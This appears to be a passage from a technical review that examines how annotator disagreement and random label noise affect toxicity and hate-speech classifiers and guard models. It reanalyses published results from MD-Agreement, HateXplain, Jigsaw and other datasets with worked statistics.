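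*Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) compared the choices models and people made between two posts in content moderation dilemmas. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the same choice as the person 80.8% of the time, the most of any model. Each model agreed with people least on the pairs it reasoned about longest. Across models, agreement ranged from 51% to 63% on the fifth of pairs with the longest reasoning, and from 75% to 95% on the fifth with the shortest. Only one person judged each pair, so the experiment can't show how often a second person would have chosen differently.

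### Scoring against individual annotators

*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) scores a classifier against each annotator's opinion instead of the majority's. Since some votes are slips, it tries to estimate each annotator's primary label, the one that person would choose most often over many separate readings of the same text.

Jigsaw's dataset makes this possible because it contains 100,696 repeat annotations, where someone rated the same comment more than once. If each vote has a chance e of differing from the person's primary label, two votes by the same person will conflict with probability r = 2e(1 − e). Solving for e gives

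e = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

Gordon and colleagues calculate this separately for comments with different levels of disagreement. Where 55% to 60% of annotators had called a comment toxic, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so e is about 0.176. The next step removes the estimated slips from the observed votes:

corrected toxic share = (observed share − e) / (1 − 2e)

For a comment with six toxic votes out of ten, this gives (0.6 − 0.176) / 0.648 = 0.65. Gordon and colleagues then draw ten labels for each comment from the corrected shares and compare the classifier's verdict with each label. About 65% of people would agree with a verdict of "toxic" on this comment, and about 35% with "not toxic".

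They applied the method to an imaginary ideal classifier that always gives the majority label, and to a real one based on a popular entry in a Jigsaw competition. The competition's measure was ROC AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic text above a random non-toxic one.

| Classifier | Scored against | ROC AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Majority labels | 1 | 1 | 1 |
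| Ideal | Individuals | 0.734 | 0.774 | 0.494 |
| Real | Majority labels | 0.973 | 0.527 | 0.827 |
| Real | Individuals | 0.726 | 0.514 | 0.499 |

The ideal classifier's recall is low because many toxic votes go to comments that most people accept. Suppose 10% of people would call each of 100 comments toxic, and 80% would call each of five other comments toxic. If one person labels each comment, the first group gets about ten toxic votes and the second gets about four. A classifier that flags only the second group matches the majority on every comment but catches only about four of the 14 toxic votes.

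The real classifier had almost the same recall as the ideal one when measured against individual annotators' labels, but much lower precision, so a better model could still remove many false alarms. ROC AUC does not show this difference. The ideal classifier's ROC AUC is also not a true ceiling, because that classifier gives only yes-or-no verdicts, and one that ranked comments by the share of annotators who labeled them toxic would score higher.

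The results depend on how well the method identifies slips. The ideal classifier's recall is 0.413 with no correction and 0.623 with a second method, which estimates slips from patterns across annotators. Gordon and colleagues checked their approach on 2,662 cases in which someone had rated the same comment at least three times. The correction moved the ideal classifier's accuracy only 27.4% closer to the figure based on people's most frequent answers. The correction also gives a classifier no credit when an annotator would have accepted either verdict.

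Another approach is to have models estimate the share of people who would find a text toxic. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models what percentage of a demographic group would find each of 120 comments toxic. Each comment had votes from at least 50 members of the group. For women's judgements, one estimate from a GPT model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's votes. When a test set has only three votes per text, a good model's estimate may therefore be closer to public opinion than the label it is graded against.

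### Dropping disputed texts or reporting them separately

Some researchers drop disputed texts from their test sets, which makes scores look better. GPT-4o's zero-shot accuracy was 80.4% on all of MD-Agreement and 94.0% on the unanimous tweets alone. The model was the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the choice of test tweets and not from training. Weighting its results by the estimated agreement levels in the original pool of 400,000 tweets gives an accuracy of about 87%.

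Dropping disputed texts from the test set can make sense. On clear texts, a mismatch with the label is almost certainly the classifier's mistake, while labels decided by close votes add noise that can hide real differences between classifiers. HateCheck, which tests for specific weaknesses, discarded disputed sentences because a doubtful label would be useless for that purpose.

Gordon and colleagues object that a classifier used on a website will still have to label disputed comments, and that users will still hold the opinions the test left out. Two classifiers could have identical scores on unanimous comments, yet one might flag 20% of the disputed ones and the other 80%, and users would notice the difference.

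Leonardelli and colleagues want test sets to include more disputed texts. This makes it easier to measure performance on those texts, but it makes the overall score a poorer guide to performance on ordinary traffic. Reporting results by agreement level avoids this problem, because each website can weight the results by its own mix of texts. It also shows how performance differs between agreement levels. When Muhumuza and colleagues trained BERT on HateXplain's majority labels, its accuracy was 0.801 on posts with unanimous votes and 0.579 on the others, for an overall accuracy of 0.691.

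For weak-agreement texts, the share that a classifier flags is often more informative than its accuracy, because disputed labels limit how high accuracy can go. These groups of texts also need to be large. With only 113 texts, as in the relabelled OffensEval sample, an accuracy of 65% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so an apparent five-point gain from a new training set could easily be chance.

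## Training on examples with high, medium and low agreement

Two research groups trained classifiers on MD-Agreement tweets sorted by agreement level. *Agreeing to Disagree* reports that weak-agreement tweets make a classifier worse, while Lu and colleagues, working four years later with larger models, report that these tweets make it better. The results conflict much less when the training sets being compared are the same size.

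### BERT on 900 tweets per level

Leonardelli and colleagues trained BERT for 15 passes on each of their balanced sets of 900 tweets, one per agreement level, and on combinations of these sets. They scored every version on the same held-out tweets, separately for each of the three topics, and averaged the three F1 scores. They also tried first training BERT on an older collection of about 100,000 tweets labeled for abuse and hate.

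| Training tweets | Number | F1 | F1 with the older collection first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 900 | 0.746 | 0.757 |
| Mild | 900 | 0.734 | 0.753 |
| Weak | 900 | 0.639 | 0.683 |
| Unanimous and mild | 1,800 | 0.755 | 0.756 |
| Unanimous and weak | 1,800 | 0.723 | 0.730 |
| Mild and weak | 1,800 | 0.728 | 0.724 |
| All three | 2,700 | 0.745 | 0.752 |

One dissenting vote in five barely lowered F1, but two lowered it by about 0.11. BERT reached an F1 of 0.667 when trained only on the older collection, which was better than when it was trained only on 900 weak-agreement tweets, even though those tweets were about the right topics. Training on the older collection first and then on the same 900 tweets raised F1 slightly, to 0.683.

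Adding the weak-agreement tweets to the training data lowered F1 in all three comparisons. F1 fell from 0.746 to 0.723 when they were added to unanimous tweets, from 0.734 to 0.728 when added to mild-agreement tweets, and from 0.755 to 0.745 when added to both. A shortage of training text can't explain these drops, since adding the tweets made each training set larger.

Two of these three drops are small, and Leonardelli and colleagues report no repeated runs or margins of error. Their scores for the separate topics give a rough idea of the noise. The table shows how much F1 changed when they added the weak-agreement tweets.

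| Added to | Black Lives Matter | COVID-19 | US election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | −0.024 | −0.019 | −0.026 |
| Mild | −0.007 | +0.014 | −0.027 |
| Unanimous and mild | −0.018 | −0.020 | +0.010 |

Only the first row is consistent. The other two average drops could plausibly vanish in another run.

The same doubt applies to the tests on unfamiliar topics, in which BERT was trained on two topics and classified tweets about the third. With 600 training tweets, average F1 was 0.719 for unanimous, 0.677 for mild and 0.567 for weak agreement. Adding weak-agreement tweets again lowered all three averages, from 0.719 to 0.714, from 0.677 to 0.659, and from 0.732 to 0.722. But the last drop combines a gain of 0.041 on Black Lives Matter with losses of 0.022 on COVID-19 and 0.050 on the election. An average difference of 0.01 means very little when scores on single topics change by two to five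 times as much.

The large gap between training on unanimous tweets and training on weak-agreement tweets is a safer finding, because it appears in every topic, whether or not BERT had seen that topic in training. Adding the older collection narrowed the gap on unfamiliar topics from 0.152 to 0.089, so that collection supplied some general knowledge about offensive language that BERT had failed to learn from disputed tweets.

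### Close votes against coin flips

The table shows how far F1 fell when Leonardelli and colleagues replaced the weak-agreement labels with random ones.

| Training tweets | F1 with the real weak-agreement labels | F1 with random ones |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.639 | 0.505 |
| Mild and weak | 0.728 | 0.657 |
| Unanimous and weak | 0.723 | 0.684 |
| All three | 0.745 | 0.719 |

A score of 0.505 is about what guessing would give on balanced data. Training on unanimous tweets alone gave 0.746. In the third row, adding 900 close-vote tweets with their real labels lowered that score by 0.023, and adding them with random labels lowered it by 0.062. The real labels did a little over a third as much harm as the random ones.

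Leonardelli and colleagues conclude that disputed tweets should be neither settled by a coin flip nor removed. Their results support rejecting coin flips but not keeping disputed tweets in training data, because leaving them out gave the higher average F1 in every comparison they published. The case for keeping them in test sets doesn't depend on these scores.

### Most of the loss is on clear tweets

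For three of the training sets, Leonardelli and colleagues broke the scores down by the agreement level of the test tweets.

| Training tweets | Number | Unanimous test tweets | Mild | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 900 | 0.847 | 0.763 | 0.552 |
| Weak | 900 | 0.662 | 0.639 | 0.567 |
| Unanimous and mild | 1,800 | 0.860 | 0.768 | 0.574 |

Replacing 900 unanimous training tweets with 900 weak-agreement ones lowered F1 by 0.185 on unanimous test tweets and by 0.124 on mild-agreement ones, but raised it by 0.015 on weak-agreement ones. The losses resemble a much stronger form of the hard case bias that Beigman Klebanov and Beigman described, though here the classifier had no clear examples to learn from.

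The paper's overall claim that training sets with high or mild agreement do better in all cases holds only for the set of 1,800 examples, which is twice as large as the others. Of the two sets of 900, the weak-agreement set did slightly better on weak-agreement tests (0.567 against 0.552).

That lead is weak evidence. MD-Agreement has 3,062 weak-agreement tweets, and Leonardelli and colleagues set aside a quarter of the data for testing, so they had at most about 770 of these tweets to test on. An accuracy near 55% on 770 tweets has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. Lu and colleagues, discussed below, found the opposite.

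### Larger models gained from every level

Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA3-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B with instructions. Each language model has more than 60 times as many parameters as BERT. The researchers reused the prompt from their zero-shot tests, drew 1,800 training tweets from each agreement level, ran every experiment five times and averaged the results. The table gives percentage accuracy on the 3,057 test tweets.

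| Training tweets | Number | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70.9 | 69.8 |
| Unanimous | 1,800 | 75.8 | 80.2 |
| Mild | 1,800 | 77.0 | 80.4 |
| Weak | 1,800 | 74.0 | 80.1 |
| Unanimous and mild | 3,600 | 80.3 | 82.3 |
| Unanimous and weak | 3,600 | 79.3 | 82.2 |
| Mild and weak | 3,600 | 82.5 | 81.9 |
| All three | 5,400 | 84.2 | 83.9 |

Lu and colleagues take this as evidence that disputed tweets improve a classifier, especially in combination with other tweets. LLaMA3's accuracy rose by 3.5 points when weak-agreement tweets were added to unanimous ones, by 5.5 when they were added to mild ones, and by 4.0 when they were added to both. But each addition also gave the model 1,800 more tweets to learn from.

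The pattern changes in the rows with equal numbers of tweets. With 1,800 tweets, weak agreement came last in both models, though only by 0.1 of a point in Qwen2.5. With 3,600, mild plus weak was the best pair for LLaMA3 and the worst for Qwen2.5. Lu and colleagues describe the two models' results as largely consistent, which is fair for the gain from using all three levels but not for the ranking of the pairs. The three pairs in Qwen2.5 differ by at most half a point, which is less than the sampling error of a test set this size.

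Averaging over all the additions makes the effect of size easier to see. Each figure below is the mean change from adding one agreement level to each of the other two separately and to both together.

| Level added | BERT, F1 × 100 | LLaMA3-8B, accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | +4.1 | +3.4 | +2.0 |
| Mild | +4.0 | +6.0 | +1.9 |
| Weak | −1.3 | +4.3 | +1.7 |

All nine of Lu and colleagues' additions raised Qwen2.5's accuracy by 1.5 to 2.1 points, regardless of the tweets' level of agreement. The simplest explanation is that the model benefited from 1,800 more labelled tweets of any kind. BERT was the exception, becoming more accurate with clear and fairly clear tweets and less accurate with disputed ones.

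Neither the BERT experiment nor Lu and colleagues' study included a larger training set of only unanimous tweets, which would settle this. MD-Agreement's training portion has enough of them to compare a set of 2,700 unanimous tweets with a set of 1,800 unanimous and 900 weak-agreement tweets.

The results by test level don't suggest that training on weak-agreement tweets helps models classify other weak-agreement tweets better than training on unanimous ones. On weak-agreement test tweets, LLaMA3 scored 56.3% after weak-agreement training and 58.2% after unanimous training, while Qwen2.5 scored 60.9% and 61.2%. Both models scored highest on these tweets after training on all three agreement levels, at 64.4% and 65.4%, but this training also produced their highest scores on unanimous tweets.

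Lu and colleagues also tested LLaMA3 on the Implicit Hate Corpus, a dataset of veiled hate speech. It scored 58.9% before training on the tweets, and 59.2%, 59.4% and 59.1% after training on those with unanimous, mild and weak agreement. The 0.3-point spread between the last three scores is too small to justify choosing a level, though Lu and colleagues see mild agreement as the best balance between challenge and clarity. It is clearer that training on 1,800 tweets, whatever their agreement level, hardly helped with a different kind of text.

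### Confidence error

Lu and colleagues also measured how closely each model's confidence matched the annotators' votes. For each tweet, they again collected five answers from each model and squared the difference between the share of "yes" answers and the share of annotators who had voted "offensive". The average over all tweets is the mean squared error, and a lower value means a closer match.

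For a tweet with three offensive votes out of five, a model that always answers "yes" has an error of (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. One that always answers "no" has an error of 0.36. A model that never changes its answer therefore can't get below 0.16 on weak-agreement tweets, even if it matches every majority. If its accuracy is a, its error there is

0.16 × a + 0.36 × (1 − a) = 0.36 − 0.20 × a

| LLaMA3-8B trained on | Error, all tweets | Error, weak-agreement tweets |
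|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.186 | 0.229 |
| Unanimous | 0.167 | 0.237 |
| Mild | 0.155 | 0.229 |
| Weak | 0.135 | 0.167 |
| Mild and weak | 0.108 | 0.198 |
| All three | 0.111 | 0.215 |

Training on weak-agreement examples gave by far the lowest error on disputed tweets. At the same accuracy of 56.3%, a model that always gave the same answer to a given tweet would have had an error of 0.247, so this model must often have given different answers to the same tweet. Lu and colleagues regard this result as better alignment with human judgement, and it may be. Based on the loss formula, conflicting labels on similar tweets should pull a model's scores towards the middle.

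However, a model can get a low error on disputed tweets without being able to detect offensive language. A program that flipped a fair coin five times for each tweet would average 0.06 on them, far better than any of these models, but 0.30 on unanimous tweets, so a developer needs to look at both figures. The weak-trained LLaMA3 had an error of 0.102 on unanimous tweets, slightly lower than the unanimous-trained version's 0.106, although it was 2.5 points less accurate on them.

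The improvement did not carry over to the second model, Qwen2.5-7B. Its error on weak-agreement tweets was 0.231 after training on unanimous tweets and 0.224 after training on weak-agreement tweets. Training on disputed examples doesn't reliably teach a model to give uncertain predictions, at least when each tweet has one hard label.

### Disputed tweets as examples in a prompt

A developer can also show a language model a few labelled examples in the prompt, without changing the model. Lu and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, using one offensive and one inoffensive tweet per agreement level. Each prompt therefore had two, four or six examples, depending on whether it covered one, two or all three levels.

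| Examples in the prompt | Number | GPT-4o accuracy | Qwen2.5-72B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 2 | 80.9 | 77.9 |
| Mild | 2 | 81.3 | 79.1 |
| Weak | 2 | 81.2 | 82.6 |
| Unanimous and mild | 4 | 83.7 | 81.4 |
| Unanimous and weak | 4 | 83.9 | 82.4 |
| Mild and weak | 4 | 82.1 | 83.0 |
| All three | 6 | 83.5 | 82.0 |

GPT-4o scored 80.1% without examples. With two examples, the level of annotator agreement on them made almost no difference. With four, it scored higher when annotators had agreed unanimously on two of them. Adding examples also raised its confidence error on weak-agreement tweets from 0.192 to between 0.198 and 0.211.

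With Qwen2.5-72B, however, two weak-agreement tweets raised accuracy 4.6 points more than two unanimous ones did, a difference that the number of examples can't explain. One possible reason is that untrained models flag too many tweets as offensive. A tweet that only a narrow majority labelled inoffensive, such as "Set fire to Fox News (metaphorically)", shows the model how much the annotators tolerated, whereas a cheerful greeting adds nothing new. If so, the benefit should appear mainly as fewer false alarms, but Lu and colleagues don't report false alarms for these prompts.

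This is the best evidence in either study that disputed examples can be more useful than clear ones, but it comes from only one model, and the effect didn't appear in GPT-4o.

### Why the two studies disagree

The amount of training data probably explains most of the conflict. BERT gained only 0.009 in F1 when its training set grew from 900 unanimous tweets to 1,800 unanimous and mild ones, so extra data could do little to mask the harm from disputed tweets. LLaMA3 gained 4.5 points of accuracy from the equivalent change to its training set. If disputed tweets lowered its accuracy by a point or two, the benefit of the extra text would more than offset the loss.

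The models also differ in their earlier training. The gap between unanimous and weak-agreement training was 10.7 points of F1 for plain BERT and 7.4 for BERT first trained on the older collection. In accuracy, it was 1.8 points for LLaMA3 and 0.1 for Qwen2.5. A model that can already recognize offensive language fairly well seems to depend less on the quality of its new examples. But the mixture of unanimous and weak-agreement tweets still lowered the score of BERT with the older collection by 0.027, so earlier training on similar material doesn't fully prevent such losses.

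Part of the difference may come from when training stopped. Lu and colleagues kept the version of the model that did best on a separate set of tweets. Leonardelli and colleagues used a fixed 15 passes, which was long enough for BERT to memorise individual labels. Memorised labels do more harm when they come from close votes, as explained earlier.

The choice of measure could also matter, because one study reports F1 on balanced tweets and the other reports accuracy on a test set that is one-third offensive. On such a set, accuracy can rise while F1 falls. Suppose 333 of 1,000 tweets are offensive. A classifier that correctly flags 280 of them and wrongly flags 180 others has an accuracy of 76.7% and an F1 of 0.71. If it flags fewer tweets, 210 correctly and 80 wrongly, its accuracy rises to 79.7% but its F1 falls to 0.67.

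This can't explain all of LLaMA3's improvement. F1 can also be written as

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + errors)

where TP is the number of offensive tweets that the classifier catches. After training on all three levels, LLaMA3 made about 482 errors on the test set, which has 1,018 offensive tweets. In the worst case every error was a miss, so it caught 536 and had an F1 of 0.69. Untrained, it had an F1 of 0.65 on the whole dataset. Its F1 therefore almost certainly rose, but the same calculation can't rank the training sets against each other, because the possible ranges overlap.

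Class balance is harder to rule out. Leonardelli and colleagues made every set half offensive. Lu and colleagues can't have done so with 1,800 tweets per level, because they would have needed 900 offensive tweets at each level, and the training portion has only 475 with unanimous votes, 635 with mild agreement and 852 with weak agreement. If they drew at random within each level, the offensive share would be 17% for unanimous, 33% for mild and 45% for weak agreement, as reported earlier. The test set is 33% offensive.

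Mild agreement, the best single level for both models, has almost exactly the same share of offensive tweets as the test set, and so does the mixture of all three levels, at about 32%. A classifier that has learned the right share will tend to be more accurate, which may partly explain LLaMA3's better results with mild agreement. It isn't the full explanation, since unanimous plus weak (31%) also came close and was LLaMA3's worst pair. Precision and recall for each training set would show how much of the ranking comes from flagging too many or too few tweets.

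### Unanimous against majority labels in HateXplain

Two preprints make a stronger claim for unanimous labels. Both use HateXplain and several classifiers, of which ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, did best. *More Than a Model* (2025) keeps the three classes and reports a weighted F1 of 0.8165 with unanimous labels and 0.6894 with majority labels. *The Reliability Fallacy* (2025) merges hate speech and offensive posts into one toxic class and reports 0.8126 with unanimous labels and 0.7447 with majority labels. Weighted F1 counts each class in proportion to its size. Both preprints attribute the lower scores with majority labels to ambiguous training labels.

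In both preprints, the test sets changed along with the training sets, because the researchers divided the unanimous and majority datasets separately into training, tuning and test portions. The classifier trained on unanimous posts was therefore tested only on unanimous posts. The one trained on majority labels was tested on a set in which 32% of the posts had split votes, or 49% with three classes.

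Both preprints cut the majority dataset at random to the size of the unanimous one to check whether size explained the difference in scores. The scores stayed about the same, at roughly 0.69 for ALBERT with three classes. This rules out the amount of data as the cause, but the smaller dataset still had disputed posts in its test portion.

The results of Muhumuza and colleagues show how much the choice of test posts alone can change a model's score. The accuracy of their majority-label BERT model was 0.110 higher on unanimous posts than on the whole test set. *More Than a Model* reports a drop of 0.127. The models and measures aren't identical, but the choice of test posts could account for most of that drop and possibly all of it.

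It may also explain a second finding in *More Than a Model*, that ambiguity does more harm when the task is more complex. F1 fell by 0.127 with three classes and by 0.068 with two. But merging two classes makes many split votes unanimous, so the two-class test was also less disputed.

*The Reliability Fallacy* also reports that the majority-label classifier wrongly flagged 44.0% of normal posts, against 31.1% for the unanimous one, while both missed about 12% of toxic posts. Again the tests differ, since 34% of the normal posts in the majority dataset had one toxic vote. A single classifier would produce both figures if it flagged 31% of the undisputed normal posts and 69% of the disputed ones. A rate of 69% is rather high, since the results of Muhumuza and colleagues imply that their model misjudged about 43% of such posts. Training on split votes may therefore have caused some of the extra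 false alarms.

The researchers also compared which words mattered most to LightGBM, a classifier built from decision trees, and this comparison doesn't depend on the test posts. LightGBM relied heavily on explicit slurs when trained on unanimous labels, and milder words such as "stupid" also ranked high when it was trained on majority labels. The researchers treat this as dilution, but a website that wants to catch ordinary insults would need a classifier that responds to those words.

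Better labels can also appear to make a classifier worse when the training and test labels are changed together. Lopez Long, O'Neil and Kübler (2021), in *On the Interaction between Annotation Quality and Classifier Performance*, relabelled the comments that crowdworkers had called abusive in two samples of Jigsaw's data. They rejected more than half of those labels, mostly on comments that argued with someone without insulting them. When they retrained and retested an older type of classifier on the new labels, macro-F1 fell from 0.625 to 0.539 in one sample and from 0.650 to 0.588 in the other. The new test was harder because abusive comments were rarer and the classifier now had to distinguish abuse from arguments and from discussion of abuse.

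### Extra practice on examples that a guard model finds difficult

Developers of guard models often have no individual annotators' votes, so they use the model's behavior to find borderline examples. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to write out its reasoning before deciding whether a prompt or a chatbot's reply was harmful. They then had the trained model classify each training example four times. It was right all four times on 85% of the examples. They called an example difficult if the model was right two or three times.

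Many of the examples that the model got wrong nearly every time may be label errors, so leaving them out is a sensible precaution, but people would not necessarily disagree about the ones that remain. Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez (2025), in *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves*, compared annotator disagreement, behaviour during training and model confidence across 29 models and three datasets. The measures were correlated, but one did not rise steadily with another. Results for examples that are difficult for a model are therefore weak evidence about examples that annotators dispute.

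Sreedhar and colleagues added the difficult examples to the original training set a second time and trained the model for another round. Its average F1 on safety benchmarks rose from 0.841 to 0.848. The gain was larger on chatbot replies (0.836 to 0.846) than on prompts (0.846 to 0.849). On benchmarks with custom safety policies, which differ from the rules used in training, F1 fell from 0.878 to 0.875.

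They call the gain small but consistent. It is only slightly larger than the variation between training runs on four random samples of 5,000 examples, which had a standard deviation of 0.005. They also got 0.847 by training the model to answer both with and without written reasoning, a change unrelated to difficulty. The comparison model had no second round of training, so some of the improvement could come from the extra training rather than the choice of examples.

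Reinforcement learning on the difficult examples made the model worse. In this method, the model writes several answers to each example, and training makes the answers with the correct label more likely. Sreedhar and colleagues tried many settings, including different penalties for false alarms and misses. Their best attempt, which started from a model fine-tuned on 5,000 random examples, gained 1% on one benchmark of chatbot replies but lost 1% to 2% on all the others, lowering average F1 by 1.1%. They also noticed that models trained this way tended to miss more harmful content.

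The two methods differed in their training data as well as their training rule. The supervised round used the whole original dataset, in which most examples were easy for the model, while the reinforcement round concentrated on the difficult ones. BERT's results on tweets suggest that removing the clear examples can by itself make a classifier worse. A fairer test would train both methods on the same mixture of easy and difficult examples.

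## Performance as the share of unreliable labels rises

The two MD-Agreement studies compare a few large blocks of tweets, so they can't show whether a classifier gets worse with the first few disputed labels or only after many. Finding out would take a series of training sets with a rising share of disputed texts, and precision and recall for each. Toxicity researchers have published few such series, if any. *Agreeing to Disagree* comes closest, with training sets in which none, a third, half or all of the tweets are disputed, but it reports only F1.

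Most published experiments that raise the share of unreliable labels do so by flipping labels at random. *A GAN and LLM-Driven Data Augmentation Framework for Dynamic Linguistic Pattern Modeling* (2026) flipped 5% to 45% of the labels in a Chinese sarcasm dataset, and every model got worse. Some researchers flip at random even when they have each annotator's vote. *Noise Correction on Subjective Datasets* (2023), which includes hate speech data, reversed the votes on a random 20% of texts, so that a 4 to 1 vote became 1 to 4.

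### Flat, steady and steep curves

Randomly flipping labels does surprisingly little harm in some experiments. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) flipped up to 30% of the training labels for LeanGuard, a guard model with 395 million parameters. F1 fell almost linearly, by 0.81 points for every 10% of labels flipped. A smaller model of another type lost 1.55 points per 10%. However, the paper argues that recall at a fixed, low false-alarm rate matters more than F1 for guard models in use.

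Performance follows a different pattern in three other experiments. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) trained a text classifier called Laya on 2,818 examples. *From Confusion to Clarity* (2026) sorted data from Flipkart, an Indian online shop, into many fine categories with about 36 training examples each. *Mitigating the Impact of Labeling Errors on Training via Rockafellian Relaxation* (Chen, Chern and colleagues, 2024) trained DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, on film reviews, half positive and half negative.

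| Task | Measure | Score at each share of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Safety (LeanGuard) | F1 | 10%: 82.2; 30%: 80.6 |
| Laya's task | Accuracy | 10%: 86.7; 20%: 83.5; 40%: 78.1 |
| Film reviews (DistilBERT) | Accuracy | 25%: 90.2; 30%: 89.5; 40%: 86.4; 45%: 80.7 |
| Flipkart categories (ModernBERT) | Macro-F1 | 10%: 68.4; 20%: 60.0; 50%: 41.8 |

LeanGuard's performance falls slowly and steadily as the share of unreliable labels rises. DistilBERT's barely falls at first and then drops faster, losing 0.7 points between 25% and 30% but 5.7 between 40% and 45%. Laya lost 0.2 points with 10% of labels wrong and 3.4 with 20%, though the faster drop could be chance because there was only one training run per level. The Flipkart curve is steep from the start.

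The amount of data probably explains much of the difference. With 36 examples in a category, there are few correct labels to offset the wrong ones. *How Much Noise Can BERT Handle?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in two datasets of easy and difficult sentences. Filtering out unreliable labels raised the area under the curve from 0.52, about as good as guessing, to 0.92 on the smaller dataset, but only from 0.92 to 0.94 on the larger one.

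In the Flipkart experiment, wrong labels also hurt ModernBERT more than missing ones. It scored 69.8 after training on half the data with its original labels, but only 41.8 on all the data with half the labels corrupted. Even with just 10% of the labels wrong, it scored 68.4, slightly worse than with half the examples removed. In a case like this, a developer who could identify the wrong labels would clearly do better to delete them. This doesn't justify deleting disputed texts as well, since a 3 to 2 vote still carries some information.

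### The Jigsaw contamination experiment

The steepest curve comes from toxicity data. Chen and colleagues took 148,000 Wikipedia comments from a Jigsaw competition and counted each as toxic if it had any of six labels, such as insult or threat. By their figure, 3% of the data was toxic. They trained a small neural network on 80% of the comments, with 1% to 20% of the labels contaminated, and tested it on the rest.

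They compared ordinary training with their own correction, Rockafellian relaxation. Both made six passes through the data. After every two passes, the correction finds examples whose loss exceeds the lowest loss by more than a set amount. It reduces their weight, sometimes to zero, and gives that weight to the examples with the lowest loss. The idea is that a wrong label usually produces a high loss.

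The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve on the test comments. A random ranking would score about 0.03.

| Labels contaminated | Ordinary training | Corrected training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.586 | 0.671 |
| 5% | 0.397 | 0.434 |
| 7% | 0.325 | 0.362 |
| 10% | 0.255 | 0.282 |
| 15% | 0.201 | 0.221 |
| 20% | 0.172 | 0.186 |

With ordinary training, the area fell by about 0.047 for each extra percentage point of contamination between 1% and 5%, but by only 0.006 per point between 15% and 20%. Four-fifths of the total loss occurred by 10%. Chen and colleagues give no result for uncontaminated labels, so the loss from the first 1% is unknown and may have been large.

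Chen and colleagues describe their method as reasonably robust. It scored higher than ordinary training at every share of unreliable labels, but as that share rose from 1% to 20%, its score fell by 72%, compared with 71% for ordinary training. One likely reason is that correct labels on rare toxic comments also produce high losses, which makes them hard to distinguish from mistakes when correcting labels.

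The scores on the test comments are safer evidence than those on the training comments, which are puzzling. At 20% contamination, ordinary training scored 0.092 on the training comments. If that score was calculated with the contaminated labels, even a random ranking should have scored about 0.22. If it was calculated with the original labels, it should have been at least close to the 0.172 on the test comments.

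### Why rare classes suffer most

The training set is four-fifths of the 148,000 comments, or 118,400, of which 3% (3,552) are toxic. Flipping 1% of all labels at random leaves 3,516 toxic comments correctly labelled and mislabels about 1,148 harmless ones as toxic, so only 75% of the "toxic" labels are right. Flipping 20% leaves 2,842 correct "toxic" labels and creates 22,970 false ones, so 11% are right.

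In general, if a share t of the texts is toxic and a share f of the labels flips,

share of "toxic" labels that are right = t(1 − f) / [t(1 − f) + (1 − t)f]

| Labels flipped | 3% toxic | 10% toxic | 50% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75% | 92% | 99% |
| 5% | 37% | 68% | 95% |
| 10% | 22% | 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 11% | 31% | 80% |

The first column falls fast and then levels off, much like the test scores. The middle column is there because the 3% figure is uncertain. The network had six outputs, one for each category, so 3% may be the average across categories. In that case, the share of comments with at least one label would be higher, but the decline would still be steep.

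If 3% of comments are toxic and 20% of labels are flipped, more than 99% of the "not toxic" labels are still correct, because there are so few toxic comments to mislabel.

If 20% of labels were flipped at random, a classifier that reproduced the same rate of errors on new comments would catch 80% of toxic comments, whether they were rare or common. Its precision and F1 would both be 0.80 on balanced data, but on data that is 3% toxic they would fall to 0.11 and 0.19. When toxic comments are rare, random flips therefore reduce the precision of the labels much more than their recall.

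A classifier doesn't have to reproduce the errors in its training labels, because random flips pull scores towards 0.5 without changing their order. With unlimited data, the area under the precision-recall curve wouldn't fall. The collapse in the Jigsaw experiment must come from limited data and the way this small network fitted it. The network may have learned from the false "toxic" labels, so that it flagged harmless comments and lost precision. Or it may have given nearly every comment a score close to the overall share of "toxic" labels, about 0.22, so that few reached the 0.5 threshold and it lost recall. Chen and colleagues' measure combines precision and recall, so it can't show which happened.

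The film review results fit this explanation, since DistilBERT still reached 90.2% accuracy with a quarter of the labels flipped. But DistilBERT had also been pretrained on general text, and accuracy is a less strict measure, so class balance explains only part of the difference.

To avoid creating many false positives, researchers sometimes flip a given share of the rare class's labels and an equal number from the common class. *When the Small-Loss Trick is Not Enough* (2024), a study of sewer inspection images, points out that this flips far fewer labels than the stated rate suggests. On the Jigsaw comments, "20% noise" by this method would change about 1,420 training labels, or 1.2%, and leave 80% of the "toxic" labels correct. Flipping 20% of all labels would change 23,680, so two papers that both report 20% noise can mean very different amounts.

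### A gentler curve on decentralised social networks

Bin Zia, Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Toxicity in the Decentralized Web and the Potential for Model Sharing*, found a much slower decline. They studied 30 servers of Pleroma, a microblogging network in which each server has its own administrator and rules. They trained a simple classifier based on word counts for each server, using Perspective API scores above 0.5 in place of the administrators' decisions.

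Average macro-F1 across the servers was 0.84 with the original training labels. Flipping 5% to 25% of those labels, to imitate administrators' mistakes and inconsistencies, gradually lowered the score. At 25%, it was 11.9% lower, or about 0.74.

The mild decline is surprising given the arithmetic above. About 12% of the posts were toxic, so flipping a quarter of the labels would leave only 29% of the "toxic" labels correct. One reason may be that the servers held over 300,000 posts each on average. A word-count classifier also has less room to memorise individual labels, and Perspective's labels probably follow words more closely than people's votes do.

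Macro-F1 also hides some of the damage. If F1 on non-toxic posts had stayed at 0.96, F1 on toxic posts, the class a moderator cares about, would have had to fall by more than a quarter, from 0.72 to 0.52, to produce the same averages.

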